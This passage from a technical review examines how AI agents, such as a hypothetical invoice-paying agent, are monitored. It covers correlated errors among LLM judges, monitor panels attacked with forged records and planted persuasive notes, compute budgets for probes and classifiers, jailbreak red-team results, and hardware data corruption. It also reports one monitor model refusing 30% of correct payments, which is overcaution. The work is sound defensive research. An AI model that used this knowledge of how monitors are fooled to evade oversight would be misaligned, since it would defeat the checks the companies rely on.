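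The developers' names are also a poor guide to how different two models are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that developers train on overlapping public text and sometimes start from the same base models. It recommends measuring how strongly the models' errors correlate, and repeating the measurement whenever a model changes. This would provide evidence of dissimilarity, which designers of airborne software usually lack.

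### Panels that vote

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority answer counted as correct. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation of errors)

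On the main dataset, nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of these items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges.

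Human disagreement about an item explained only 7% of that gap on the main dataset. If the same holds for invoices, a clerk's sense of which ones are difficult would be a poor guide to which ones the monitors will fail on together.

Panels can still be worthwhile. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online products. The 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Tieman and Markou also found that five-model panels chosen for process diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels not chosen this way.

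*Semantic Quorum Assurance* reports a much larger improvement from a panel that must include different model families and roles, such as a security auditor and a database administrator. In cloud infrastructure test scenarios, the panel reduced unsafe approvals from 18.5% with a single checker to 0.3%, excluding ambiguous cases. But the panel's members could also veto actions and had access to different system data, so the improvement can't be credited to model diversity alone.

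### Twelve monitors and three records

Zanolini tested what happens when monitors read different records. An agent proposes a payment and attaches a note justifying it. Twelve monitors check the payment, one for each pairing of a model with a record. The four models are small ones from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and Google, and the three records are the invoice e-mail, the supplier's entry in the accounting system, and the supplier's online portal. Every monitor also reads the agent's note. The suppliers and payments are fictional.

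The attacks forge a record or plant persuasive text in a record or the agent's note. Some aim to get a fraudulent payment approved, and others to get a correct one blocked. A rule for combining the verdicts is safe if it never lets a bad payment through, and live if it never blocks a good one. A rule that blocks every payment is safe but useless, so a test needs both kinds of attack.

Zanolini ran each attack on 20 payments in a pilot study and 40 in a second study, and recorded which monitors gave the wrong verdict at least half the time. The result is a list of sets of monitors that can fail together, which researchers in distributed computing call a fail-prone system. The usual assumption is instead that any monitors might fail, up to a fixed number such as three out of twelve.

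Zanolini pre-registered both studies, fixing the hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the data. The pilot put all the sets on one list. According to the classical theory, no rule can be both safe and live if two sets on the list together contain every monitor. Two of the pilot's sets did, so the planned larger study did not go ahead.

But the sets differed with the attacker's aim. The largest sets that approved frauds each contained the four readers of one record. The largest sets that blocked correct payments contained eight to ten monitors across all three records, because every monitor read the agent's note. Zanolini therefore made a separate list for each aim and tested this approach on new payments and attacks.

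With separate lists, a safe and live rule exists only if

A ∪ R ≠ M

for every set A that an attack can lead to approve a fraud and every set R that an attack can lead to block a correct payment. M is the set of all monitors, so the condition means that no A and R together may include everyone.

Suppose a planted note causes every monitor except the invoice readers to reject a correct payment. The next day, a forged invoice causes the invoice readers to approve a fraudulent payment, while every other monitor rejects it. The harness receives the same verdicts on both days, so any rule based only on those verdicts will give the wrong result on one of them.

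Zanolini's rule allows a payment if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different records. It blocks a payment based on a forged invoice even if four monitors approve it, because all four read only the invoice. It allows a correct payment even if a planted note leaves it with only two approvals, as long as those two monitors read different records. Vote counting can't get both cases right, because a threshold that accepts two approvals also accepts four.

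In the second study, the two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best counting rule, which gave more weight to monitors that had been accurate in training, blocked 7.4%. Both let through 0.1% of frauds. A simple majority vote blocked 57% of correct payments. Most payments in the test were under attack, so these rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

The advantage was smaller, at 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points, when the test used attacks aimed at a model family that was not used in tuning the rules. In three of four cases, it was below the 5 points that Zanolini had set in advance as a practically important difference.

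Pairs of monitors that read the same record tended to fail together (a correlation of 0.70), while belonging to the same model family was almost uncorrelated with joint failure (0.01). The experiment's design explains part of this, because a forged record can mislead only the monitors that read it. The more informative result is that persuasive text in the agent's note, which all twelve monitors read, almost never got a fraud approved. If it had, monitors that read different records could have approved the same fraud, and the two-source rule would have been unsafe.

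### The failed worst-case test

Zanolini had also predicted that the condition A ∪ R ≠ M would hold for all the attacks in the second study, but it did not. One planted note led ten of the twelve monitors to block correct payments. The two that still approved them both read the invoice, and a forged invoice could make those two approve a fraud. Therefore, no rule for these twelve monitors could be both safe and live against every attack in the study, which Zanolini reports as a negative result.

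A second pre-registered group of monitors included a rule engine, which compares the payment's details with the accounting record and ignores persuasive text. Under the attack that had broken the condition, the engine and the two invoice readers all approved the correct payment, so the approvals again covered two records. The condition held for every attack measured on this group. The two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, while the best counting rule blocked 5.8%.

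The rule engine can still fail if someone forges the accounting record. A company needs 2*b* + 1 monitors that text cannot manipulate, each with its own record, to keep correct payments going through when an attacker can forge *b* records and manipulate every model. If the attacker can forge one record, the company needs three of these monitors, and the two with accurate records still approve correct payments.

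Zanolini concedes that three rule engines would be enough if all three records were structured tables. But the invoice is an e-mail and the portal is a web page, so a model has to read them. Code that compares fields would also miss a duplicate payment that matched every record.

Hiding the agent's note from the monitors is a protection that uses fewer resources. When Zanolini did this, attacks that used the note to get payments blocked stopped working. The monitors also lose an explanation that might help them, so a company could give the note to a separate reviewer that can ask for human attention but can't block a payment.

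### Larger models from different developers

Zanolini later repeated part of the pilot with much stronger models, without pre-registration. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra gave the same verdict in all 1,020 cases, and Gemini 4 Argon differed in one. Opus and Astra were wrong exactly when the record they read contained forged details. Against these attacks, using models from three developers would have been little better than running one model three times.

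How monitors responded to persuasion depended on the model. Planted notes led the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 to block 45% of the correct payments they targeted, but had no effect on Opus or Astra. DeepSeek was about as susceptible as a far smaller Qwen model, so size did not reliably predict susceptibility. Opus refused 30% of correct payments when a line in the evidence looked like a sign of tampering, whereas Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none.

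Zanolini also used DeepSeek to write attacks for Opus, and none of the 640 test verdicts was wrong. But the whole search cost only about $76, and a determined attacker might spend far more. Because nothing persuaded Opus or Astra, the two-source rule did no better for them than other rules that require approvals from two records but not all three. Counting sources is most useful when an attacker can persuade some monitors but not all.

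### A different model or a different record

In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of diversity directly. Their agents proposed actions such as restarting jobs or changing access rights. A small model checked each proposal against data from the same source as the agent's. The researchers then added a second check and allowed an action only if both approved it.

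| Second check | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, separate source | 33.3% |
| Different model, separate source | 22.9% |

Using a separate data source reduced unsafe approvals by 41 percentage points, and using a different model reduced them by 11. The 11 points may overstate the value of model diversity, because the second model may have caught more unsafe actions by rejecting more actions of every kind. When both models read the same data, the second wrongly rejected 31% of safe actions and the first 12%.

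The scenarios also favoured a separate source, because many involved outdated data. When every source was outdated, a checker with a different model and a different source still approved 41% of unsafe actions.

These results qualify the engineering rule of using dissimilar hardware and software. Dissimilarity protects against faults inside the checker, as when Airbus's second type of computer kept working after heat shut down the first. But dissimilarity can't correct a false input, so a different processor would not have helped the 737 MAX while MCAS relied on one faulty sensor. For payments that records can confirm, a company should therefore probably add a second record before it pays for a model from a second developer.

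The harness also has to track where each record came from. If a clerk copied a new supplier's account number from the first invoice into the supplier file, the invoice and the file count as one source. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes a similar point about panels of AI agents. It defines a panel's redundancy only relative to an explicit list of possible faults. Zheng and colleagues suggest that tools attach the origin and time of the data to every result, so the harness can identify two copies of the same information.

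Even an independent record doesn't help if the facts change after the check. In tests on a live database, Zheng and colleagues had another program change the data between the check and the action in 36 runs. Every policy that relied only on models then carried out the same 12 unsafe actions. Code that checked all the conditions as part of the action allowed no unsafe actions in 216 runs. An invoice agent's payment system could likewise confirm that an approval is still valid as it sends the money.

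### Where no independent record exists

Some of an agent's work has no record to check against. If the invoice agent drafts a reply to a supplier's complaint, no file shows whether the discount it offers is sensible. A different model may then be the only automated check the company can add.

*Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) studied AI agents that tried to solve an open problem in mathematics. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed each proposed proof, and all three models had to approve it. Of the 12 attempts that reached review, Gemini approved three that claimed to solve the problem, and GPT rejected all three. If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times.

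This suggests that a second model can help without an independent record, but the evidence is limited. No expert assessed the three disputed proofs. Xu and colleagues also did not test repeated reviews by one model, and a second review by Gemini might have caught the same errors.

The panel also had a less visible fault. In 10 of the 12 reviews, Claude returned an error or unreadable output, and the software recorded each failure as a rejection. No proof could have passed, but the logs looked like those of a strict panel. A company should therefore record a missing verdict separately from a rejection, even if both block the action.

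The reviews also affected the agents' later work. The software saved mathematical statements from the reviews in a shared library, and 24 of the 93 statements it added came from criticism of rejected proofs. Some had lost their context, so a correction to one flawed proof could look like an established result. An invoice agent could make a similar mistake if it stored a monitor's remark about one suspicious account as a general fact about the supplier.

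*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the errors planted in code and documents for the *Cross-Context Review* experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, found 42.7% of the errors when it reviewed the material twice in new sessions. Replacing one of those reviews with a review by another developer's model raised the share to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

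A record helps only if the monitor can interpret it. Zheng and colleagues also tested their small models on questions about financial tables. One model approved 17% of unsafe answers when given a corrupted table and 20% when given the correct one. The other rejected every answer, including the correct ones.

Different models can also fail to decide the same claims when given the same evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), ten judges read identical evidence for 293 claims. Every judge declined to decide some claims that the reference answers marked as clearly supported or refuted, and many of these claims were the same across judges. The cause might have been incomplete evidence, a strict standard of proof or a shared error, but the experiment could not distinguish between these causes.

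The company can at least reduce what the second model has to judge in the reply to the supplier's complaint. Code can compare the order numbers, dates and prices in the draft with the company's files, leaving only the discount for the model or a clerk to assess.

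## How much computing to reserve: formulas and measured costs

Every check takes computing power that the agent could otherwise use, so a company with a fixed number of servers has to decide how much to set aside. A few simple formulas give most of the answer, using only figures the company can measure or estimate, such as how long a check takes and how soon a mistake does harm.

### Tests at regular intervals

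A test that takes time *t* and runs once every *T* uses a share *t*/*T* of the machine's time. A lasting fault, such as a damaged chip, may begin at any moment between two tests, so it goes undetected for *T*/2 on average. For example, testing for two minutes every hour uses 3.3% of the machine's time, and a fault goes undetected for 30 minutes on average and an hour at worst.

Multiplying the two formulas gives

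(*t*/*T*) × (*T*/2) = *t*/2

For a given test, halving the average wait doubles the share of computing time the test uses. Running a two-minute test every ten minutes instead of every hour cuts the average wait from 30 minutes to five, but raises that share from 3.3% to 20%. Splitting the test into ten 12-second pieces and running one every six minutes doesn't shorten the wait, because the test still reaches each part of the machine only once an hour.

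If each test detects the fault only with probability *c*, independently of the other tests, the average wait rises to

*T* × (1/*c* − 1/2)

An hourly test that detects a fault half the time therefore takes 90 minutes on average to detect a persistent fault. Hourly tests miss most brief faults. A one-minute fault overlaps a two-minute hourly test only about 5% of the time.

The harness can test the invoice agent by mixing old invoices with known answers in with the real ones. If two of every 60 invoices are tests, they again use 3.3% of the computing. At 60 invoices an hour, the tests come 30 minutes apart, so a fault that garbles every reply affects about 15 invoices on average before a test exposes it.

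### Deadlines and delays

Whether those 15 invoices matter depends on when the money leaves. The average wait is the wrong figure to compare with that deadline, because half of all faults wait longer. In the worst case, a fault begins just after a test has passed the affected part, so the company needs

*T* + *t* + reaction time < time until harm

If the bank releases payments two hours after the agent enters them, and a clerk needs half an hour to withdraw a batch, a two-minute test has to run at least every 88 minutes. Instant transfers leave no time for periodic tests, so the harness has to delay each payment to check it.

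*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured such delays for a monitor that predicts trouble. The monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. From 30 recorded runs, it learns how often one situation leads to another. During a new run, it calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. The calculation took 430 milliseconds per decision. Calculating the probabilities for all situations in advance cut this to 5 to 50 milliseconds. Over a run of 40 steps, the total delay would be about 17 seconds without the advance calculation and at most two seconds with it.

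In a driving simulator, the monitor took about 100 milliseconds per check and gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. With the loosest threshold, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its longest warning came almost 16 seconds ahead. But in one scenario, the warning came only 0.01 seconds before the violation, which is a tenth of the time a check takes and too late for anyone to act on. The strictest threshold lengthened this warning to 15 seconds but raised the false alarm rate to 100%.

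Interventions also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, which matters more than the few milliseconds that monitoring adds to each step. Without the monitor, a simulated household agent acted unsafely in 41% of runs and completed its task in 59%. A strict monitor that stopped the agent cut unsafe runs to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. When the monitor instead warned the agent and let it plan again, 14% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 48% of its tasks.

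### Two-stage checks

An expensive check doesn't have to examine every action. A cheap check can examine all of them at cost *C*₁ and pass on a share *f* to a second check, which would cost *C*₂ if it examined everything. The total cost is

*C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂

Suppose a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the agent and sends 5% of actions to a reviewing model, which adds 25% to the compute for those actions. The total overhead is 0.1% + 5% × 25% = 1.35%.

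The reviewer can catch only the bad actions that the probe sends it. If the probe sends 90% of them and the reviewer catches 90% of those, together they catch 81%. The share *f* of actions sent to the reviewer can also change suddenly. If a supplier's new invoice format leads the probe to send 40% of actions, the compute overhead rises from 1.35% to 10.1%. The company has to reserve enough compute for such days, or the reviewer will fall behind when it has the most actions to examine.

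The formula closely predicts how much compute a real system uses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, screens conversations for attempts to get help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier's compute is 1, the formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, the same share the researchers report. They then replaced the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic. The formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier total, and they report an eightfold reduction.

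### Random reviews

A company can also review a random sample of actions. If a reviewer examines 5% of actions and detects 80% of the bad ones among them, it has a 5% × 80% = 4% chance of catching any particular bad action. Sampling at this rate therefore gives very little protection against a single wrong payment.

Random reviews are much better at exposing habits. Suppose the agent has stopped looking up suppliers before it pays them, and any one of its payments could reveal this. After *n* payments, the chance that a review has exposed the habit is

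1 − (1 − 0.04)^*n*

For 50 payments, this is 87%. The formula assumes that the reviewer's chance of noticing the habit is independent from one payment to the next. If the reviewer instead recognises 80% of habits every time and the other 20% never, the chance after 50 payments is 74% and can't rise above 80% however long the sampling continues.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one action in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor detects 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Of a million actions, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are therefore real. In general,

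share of alarms that are real = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*a*)

where *b* is the share of actions that are bad, *d* the share of bad actions that the monitor detects, and *a* the false alarm rate.

A company that makes 1,000 payments a day would get about ten false alarms a day and one real alarm every 11 days. A clerk who has dismissed a hundred alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one. Better detection would hardly help, because even a monitor that caught every bad action would leave the share of real alarms just under 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise that share to 47%.

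In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory set thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because real attacks are very rare, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

A second check on every alarm also reduces false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, 81 real alarms and 100 false ones remain from the million actions, so about 45% are real. If both checks wrongly flag the same unusual but legitimate invoices, many more false alarms will remain.

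### Checks on spare capacity

Checks that run only when the servers have time to spare disappear quickly as load rises. Let *u* be the share of capacity that the agent's own work takes, and *r* the overhead of checking everything. The share of actions that the company can check is then

(1 − *u*) ÷ (*r* × *u*)

or 100% if the formula gives more than that. With an overhead of 20%, the company can check everything until the agent's work takes 83% of capacity. At 90%, it can check 56% of actions, at 95% only 26%, and at full load none.

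Aircraft computers that run several programs on one processor often prevent this with fixed time partitions, which are defined in an avionics standard called ARINC 653. The operating system repeats a fixed timetable, and each program runs only in its own slots. In a cycle of 600 milliseconds, the main program might get 500 and the checker 100. If the main program hasn't finished after 500 milliseconds, the operating system suspends it and runs the checker.

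Compute reserved for the checker may sit idle when there is little to check. A company could use it for other work that can be interrupted immediately. If the company rents its models, it can give the checker a separate account with its own usage limit, so that a busy agent can't use up the checker's allowance.

*VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents write programs that verify other agents' work. The agents had a single budget for exploring the task and testing their own programs, and most high-effort runs on two kinds of task used it up. In one run, the agent could no longer replay its intended solution, so it never confirmed that its program would accept a correct answer.

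### Measured costs in hardware

The most obvious way to check a processor is to run a second one and compare their outputs, which roughly doubles the hardware. Mahmood and McCluskey (1988) surveyed an alternative called a watchdog processor, a small coprocessor that monitors the main processor instead of repeating its work. It checks whether the main processor follows a path that the program allows and uses only the memory it should, and it can also test whether results are reasonable. They conclude that a watchdog needs less hardware than duplication and can still detect a large number of errors.

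The harness can do the same for the invoice agent by checking the order of its tool calls and which files it opens. This takes far less compute than running a second agent, but it can't detect a wrong amount if the invoice agent took all the right steps.

A check meant to use less hardware than duplication can save little or even use more. Mitra and McCluskey's *Which Concurrent Error Detection Scheme to Choose?* compares duplication with parity prediction, in which a separate circuit predicts whether the output will contain an odd or even number of ones. Across eight small circuits, parity prediction took 1% to 11% less chip area than two identical copies in five cases, and 2% to 51% more in the other three.

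They also simulated two faults occurring together, as might happen after a voltage dip. For each fault, they searched for the second fault that did most to hide it, and measured the share of wrong outputs that the check still detected. Two identical copies detected none, because the same fault in both copies produces the same wrong output. Parity prediction detected 6% to 53%, depending on the circuit. Two copies with different designs detected 30% to 70%, and did better than parity prediction in all eight circuits. These are worst cases, and most pairs of faults would be easier to detect.

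Mitra and McCluskey say a simple calculation wrongly favoured parity prediction because it assumed that errors in different output bits are independent. They suggest using differently designed copies for the circuits that calculate, and parity for the registers and wires that only store and carry data, where it saves much more. A company could similarly protect its supplier file with a checksum, which detects accidental changes with very little computing, and save its more compute-intensive checks for the agent's judgements.

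### Measured costs for AI monitors

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Anthropic study, compares several ways to screen prompts for attempts to get help with biological weapons. It reports that using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the model. To reduce this cost, the study tries two methods that reuse calculations the guarded model already makes. One retrains a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, and the other attaches a probe.

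The retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% overhead, and the best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that added 2%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the overhead at 4.25% for the layer and 0.1% for the probe, but these two figures are illustrative because the real ones depend on confidential details of the models.

The compute a probe needs is easy to estimate for a model with a known design. A simple probe needs two operations per activation, a multiplication and an addition. For an example model with 27 billion parameters, 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word). The model itself needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds less than 0.001%. Even a small separate model with 4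 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many as the probe.

The final system uses 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers, not 3.5% as much as Claude. The original classifiers had an overhead of 23%, so if the previous generation in this comparison had the same overhead, the new system would add about 0.8% to Claude's computing. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original system.

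The new system is probably no easier to break than the old one. People Anthropic paid to attack it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the old rate, they would have found about four on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence for the large saving is therefore stronger than the evidence that security improved.

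| Check | Cost | Compared with | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second processor | About 100% more hardware | One processor | Follows from the design |
| Watchdog processor (Mahmood and McCluskey) | Less hardware, no general figure | A second processor | Survey |
| Parity prediction (Mitra and McCluskey) | 11% less to 51% more chip area | Two identical circuits | Calculated from eight circuit designs |
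| Claude 3.5 Haiku as a classifier (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) | About 25% | The guarded model | Approximate |
| One retrained layer (same source) | 4.25% | The guarded model | Illustrative |
| Probe (same source) | 0.1% | The guarded model | Illustrative |
| Probe and classifier, 2026 (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) | 3.5% | The previous classifiers | Estimated from a month of real traffic |
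| Probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash (Kramár and colleagues) | About 2% | Flash checking everything | Estimated on test data |
| ProbGuard, household agent (Wang, Wei and colleagues) | 5–50 milliseconds, or 430 without advance calculation | Each decision | Measured |
| ProbGuard, driving (same source) | About 100 milliseconds | Each check | Measured |

### Verifying or solving again

A company can also spend its extra computing on having the agent do the task several times and taking the most common answer. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this with having a model verify each answer. If a model writes *S* solutions and verifies each one *V* times, and a verification is λ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

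*S* × (1 + λ*V*)

In the main experiment, a verification was twice as long as a solution. Writing four solutions and verifying each 32 times therefore took as much compute as writing 260 solutions.

Earlier comparisons of verification and voting left out the computing used to verify, which made verification look more efficient. Singhi and colleagues gave both methods equal computing and found that voting did better when the total was small. On school competition mathematics, verification needed eight times the computing to match voting and 128 times to beat it by 3.8%. With a reasoning model, verification needed four times the computing to match voting and 16 times to beat it by 2.5%. Verification helped most on hard problems, and training a model specifically to verify cut the computing needed by up to 16-fold.

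They also found that the best number of solutions grew with the 0.57th power of the compute budget, and the best number of verifications per solution with the 0.39th power. With ten times the budget, a company would generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and verify each about 2.5 times as often.

Later work suggests that no fixed rule suits every task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested several, including one adapted from Singhi and colleagues. Each fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best possible split in some setting. Iyengar instead runs a small trial with known answers, estimates the error rates from it and uses them to calculate a split. This method came within 0.8 points of the best possible split in every setting.

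The calculation also shows why extra attempts eventually stop helping. Suppose the agent gets a share *p* of hard invoices right, and a verifier accepts a share τ of right answers and *g* of wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying and the harness picks one of the accepted answers at random, the share of invoices it gets right approaches

τ*p* ÷ (τ*p* + *g*(1 − *p*))

With *p* at 50%, τ at 90% and *g* at 30%, the limit is 75%, however many attempts the company runs. One attempt gives 45%, two give 63% and three give 70%.

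With a single attempt, the verifier lowers the share of invoices the agent completes correctly from 50% to 45%, because it rejects some right answers. Iyengar found the same effect with coding agents limited to one attempt, where a verifier cut the share of software issues they solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. But a rejected answer counts as a failure in these figures. A company would much rather have its agent hold a payment than send a wrong one, and the verifier in the example stops 70% of the wrong answers. Studies that count only solved problems therefore understate the value of verification for safety.

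Using more verifiers can waste computing. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judging models. A majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single call. On harder science questions, nine calls helped by up to 4.8 percentage points. Planning that assumed independent errors left the result 1.2 to 4.8 times as far from the best split as planning without that assumption.

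A verifier can also become less reliable when the company upgrades its agent. Iyengar checked programs by 17 models against stricter tests. The ordinary tests had passed 1.5% of the faulty programs from the weakest model but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models apparently make mistakes that simple tests miss, so a company should remeasure its monitor's miss rate whenever it changes the agent.

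It is often best to split a fixed budget between making separate attempts and having a verifier compare candidates at each step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) tested different splits of a budget of 36, and six attempts with six candidates per step, or nine with four, typically did best. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), verifying selected steps instead of all of them cut verifier calls from 64 to 54 and raised accuracy from 45.0% to 51.8%. *BudgetVerify* (2026) trains a small model to decide how thoroughly to verify each answer to a financial question, which is close to what an invoice agent needs.

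### What the cheapest checks share with the agent

The AI monitors that need the least computing save it by reusing the agent's own calculations. A probe gets all its information from the agent's activations. A retrained last layer shares every earlier layer with the agent, so if the agent misreads a digit early on, the retrained layer probably works from the same misreading. A separate model reads the invoice independently but needs far more computing. In the beta-factor model, a company that saves computing by reusing the agent's calculations may be accepting a higher β.

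Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might be easier to defeat in a direct attack, partly because they are built into the model under attack. The people who wrote their test attacks did not know about the probes. Tests of the 2026 system partly address this concern, because attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness. But that system also includes a separate classifier, so the result is little evidence of how well a probe would work on its own.

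Google's results suggest that probes alone are weaker than a larger model against disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful requests as innocent-looking stories. Their chosen probe missed 42% of these, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. In a two-stage system where a low probe score ends the check, attacks that the probe misses never reach the larger model.

Simple probes also failed on very long inputs. One that averaged its score over the whole text missed 99% of attacks hidden among large amounts of code, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The chosen probe, which looks for the most suspicious short passage instead, missed 3%. This matters for agents, whose logs can grow very long.

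A monitor that shares more with the agent, such as a probe, doesn't necessarily share more with the other monitors. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, a probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used much less compute. Kramár and colleagues similarly got the fewest errors by using a probe's classification when its confidence was high and sending the other 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margins of error were wide.

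This makes a probe useful alongside a separate model, but it doesn't show that a probe catches the agent's own mistakes. In these tests, the evidence of harm was in the conversation, and the guarded model's activations could reflect it even when the model complied with the request. A well-forged invoice contains no such evidence, so if the agent processes it exactly as it would a genuine one, the probe has nothing to detect in the agent's activations.

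### A budget for the invoice agent

A company that rents its model usually can't read the activations, so its first stage has to be a small separate classifier. In this example, the classifier adds 2% overhead. That figure and the ones below are illustrative. On a bad day, the classifier sends 40% of actions to the next stage instead of 5%.

| Check | Normal day | Bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Two test invoices in every 60 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
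| Small classifier on everything, 25% reviewer on what it passes on | 3.25% | 12% |
| Random review of 5% of actions by the same reviewer | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Full second run for the 3% of payments that go to new accounts | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 10.8% | 19.6% |

The company's checks would fall behind on a bad day if it reserved only enough compute for a normal one. It should therefore reserve compute equal to about 20% of what the agent uses, or a sixth of total capacity, and lend out whatever the checks aren't using.

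The most useful check may be comparing the account number on each payment with a separately maintained supplier file, which takes almost no computing. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a separate source of data like this helped far more than a different model did. The check mainly requires staff time to keep the file accurate and to phone suppliers when their bank details change.

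## What running systems show: faulty chips, degraded serving and monitored agents

A company needs to know how its system fails in everyday use to set sensible test intervals, and planted errors don't provide that information. Several large computing companies have described failures in their own running systems, covering chips, serving software and agents. In many of these accounts, a check existed but did not cover the part of the system where the fault was.

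### Chips that return wrong results

Silent data corruption occurs when a processor calculates a wrong result and reports no error. In 2021, Google engineers described it in *Cores that don't count*. Production teams had noticed that the same few machines kept corrupting data, and investigators traced the corruption to individual processor cores. They found a few such cores per several thousand machines. If one server in 1,000 has a faulty core, a company with 20 servers has about a 2% chance of having one, while a cloud provider with 100,000 servers has about 100.

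One of Google's faulty cores made an error when encrypting data and a matching error when decrypting it. The two errors cancelled out, so any test that encrypted and decrypted a message on that core would pass, but decrypting the data on any other machine produced gibberish. This is a common-mode failure, and only a check on a different core could expose it.

Meta's engineers reported a similar case the same year in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*. Files were disappearing when a program decompressed them. The engineers eventually found a core that calculated 1.1 to the 53rd power as 0 instead of 156, although it got the 52nd power right. The program used such a calculation to work out a file's size, so when the result was 0, it treated the file as empty and didn't write it. A start-up test that used other numbers would have missed the fault.

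In 2022, Meta compared two ways of searching for these cores: running tests that last minutes on machines out of service for maintenance, and running tests that last milliseconds to seconds alongside live work. The maintenance tests take about six months to cover the whole fleet, and the short tests take about 15 days. A lasting fault that either kind can detect therefore goes undetected for three months on average with maintenance tests, and about a week with short ones.

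In one comparison, both methods found the same 70% or so of the faulty machines, the maintenance tests alone found another 23%, and the short tests alone found 7%. The maintenance tests run longer, so they can try more combinations of instructions and data. The short tests run far more often and under the conditions of real work, which probably explains why they found some faults that the maintenance tests missed. For the same reason, a company would benefit from testing its invoice agent both with a long set of old invoices at night and with single test invoices during the day.

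### Corruption while a model is in training

Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, so even rare faults are likely to occur. Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that silent corruption could affect its training every week or two (cited in Xia, Xu and colleagues, *TrainSDC*, 2026).

A wrong number can also do more lasting harm in training than in most computing. Each training step calculates the model's predictions, a score for how wrong they are (the loss), and how to adjust the model's weights. An error in any of these calculations can end up in the weights. Engineers watch the loss for signs of trouble, but *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that faulty hardware could leave the loss almost unchanged while the weights drifted from their correct values.

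Xia and colleagues studied which faults stay hidden. They trained two small models and, in 1% of training steps, flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers. They did this separately for each part of the model and recorded the largest change in the loss and the change remaining at the end.

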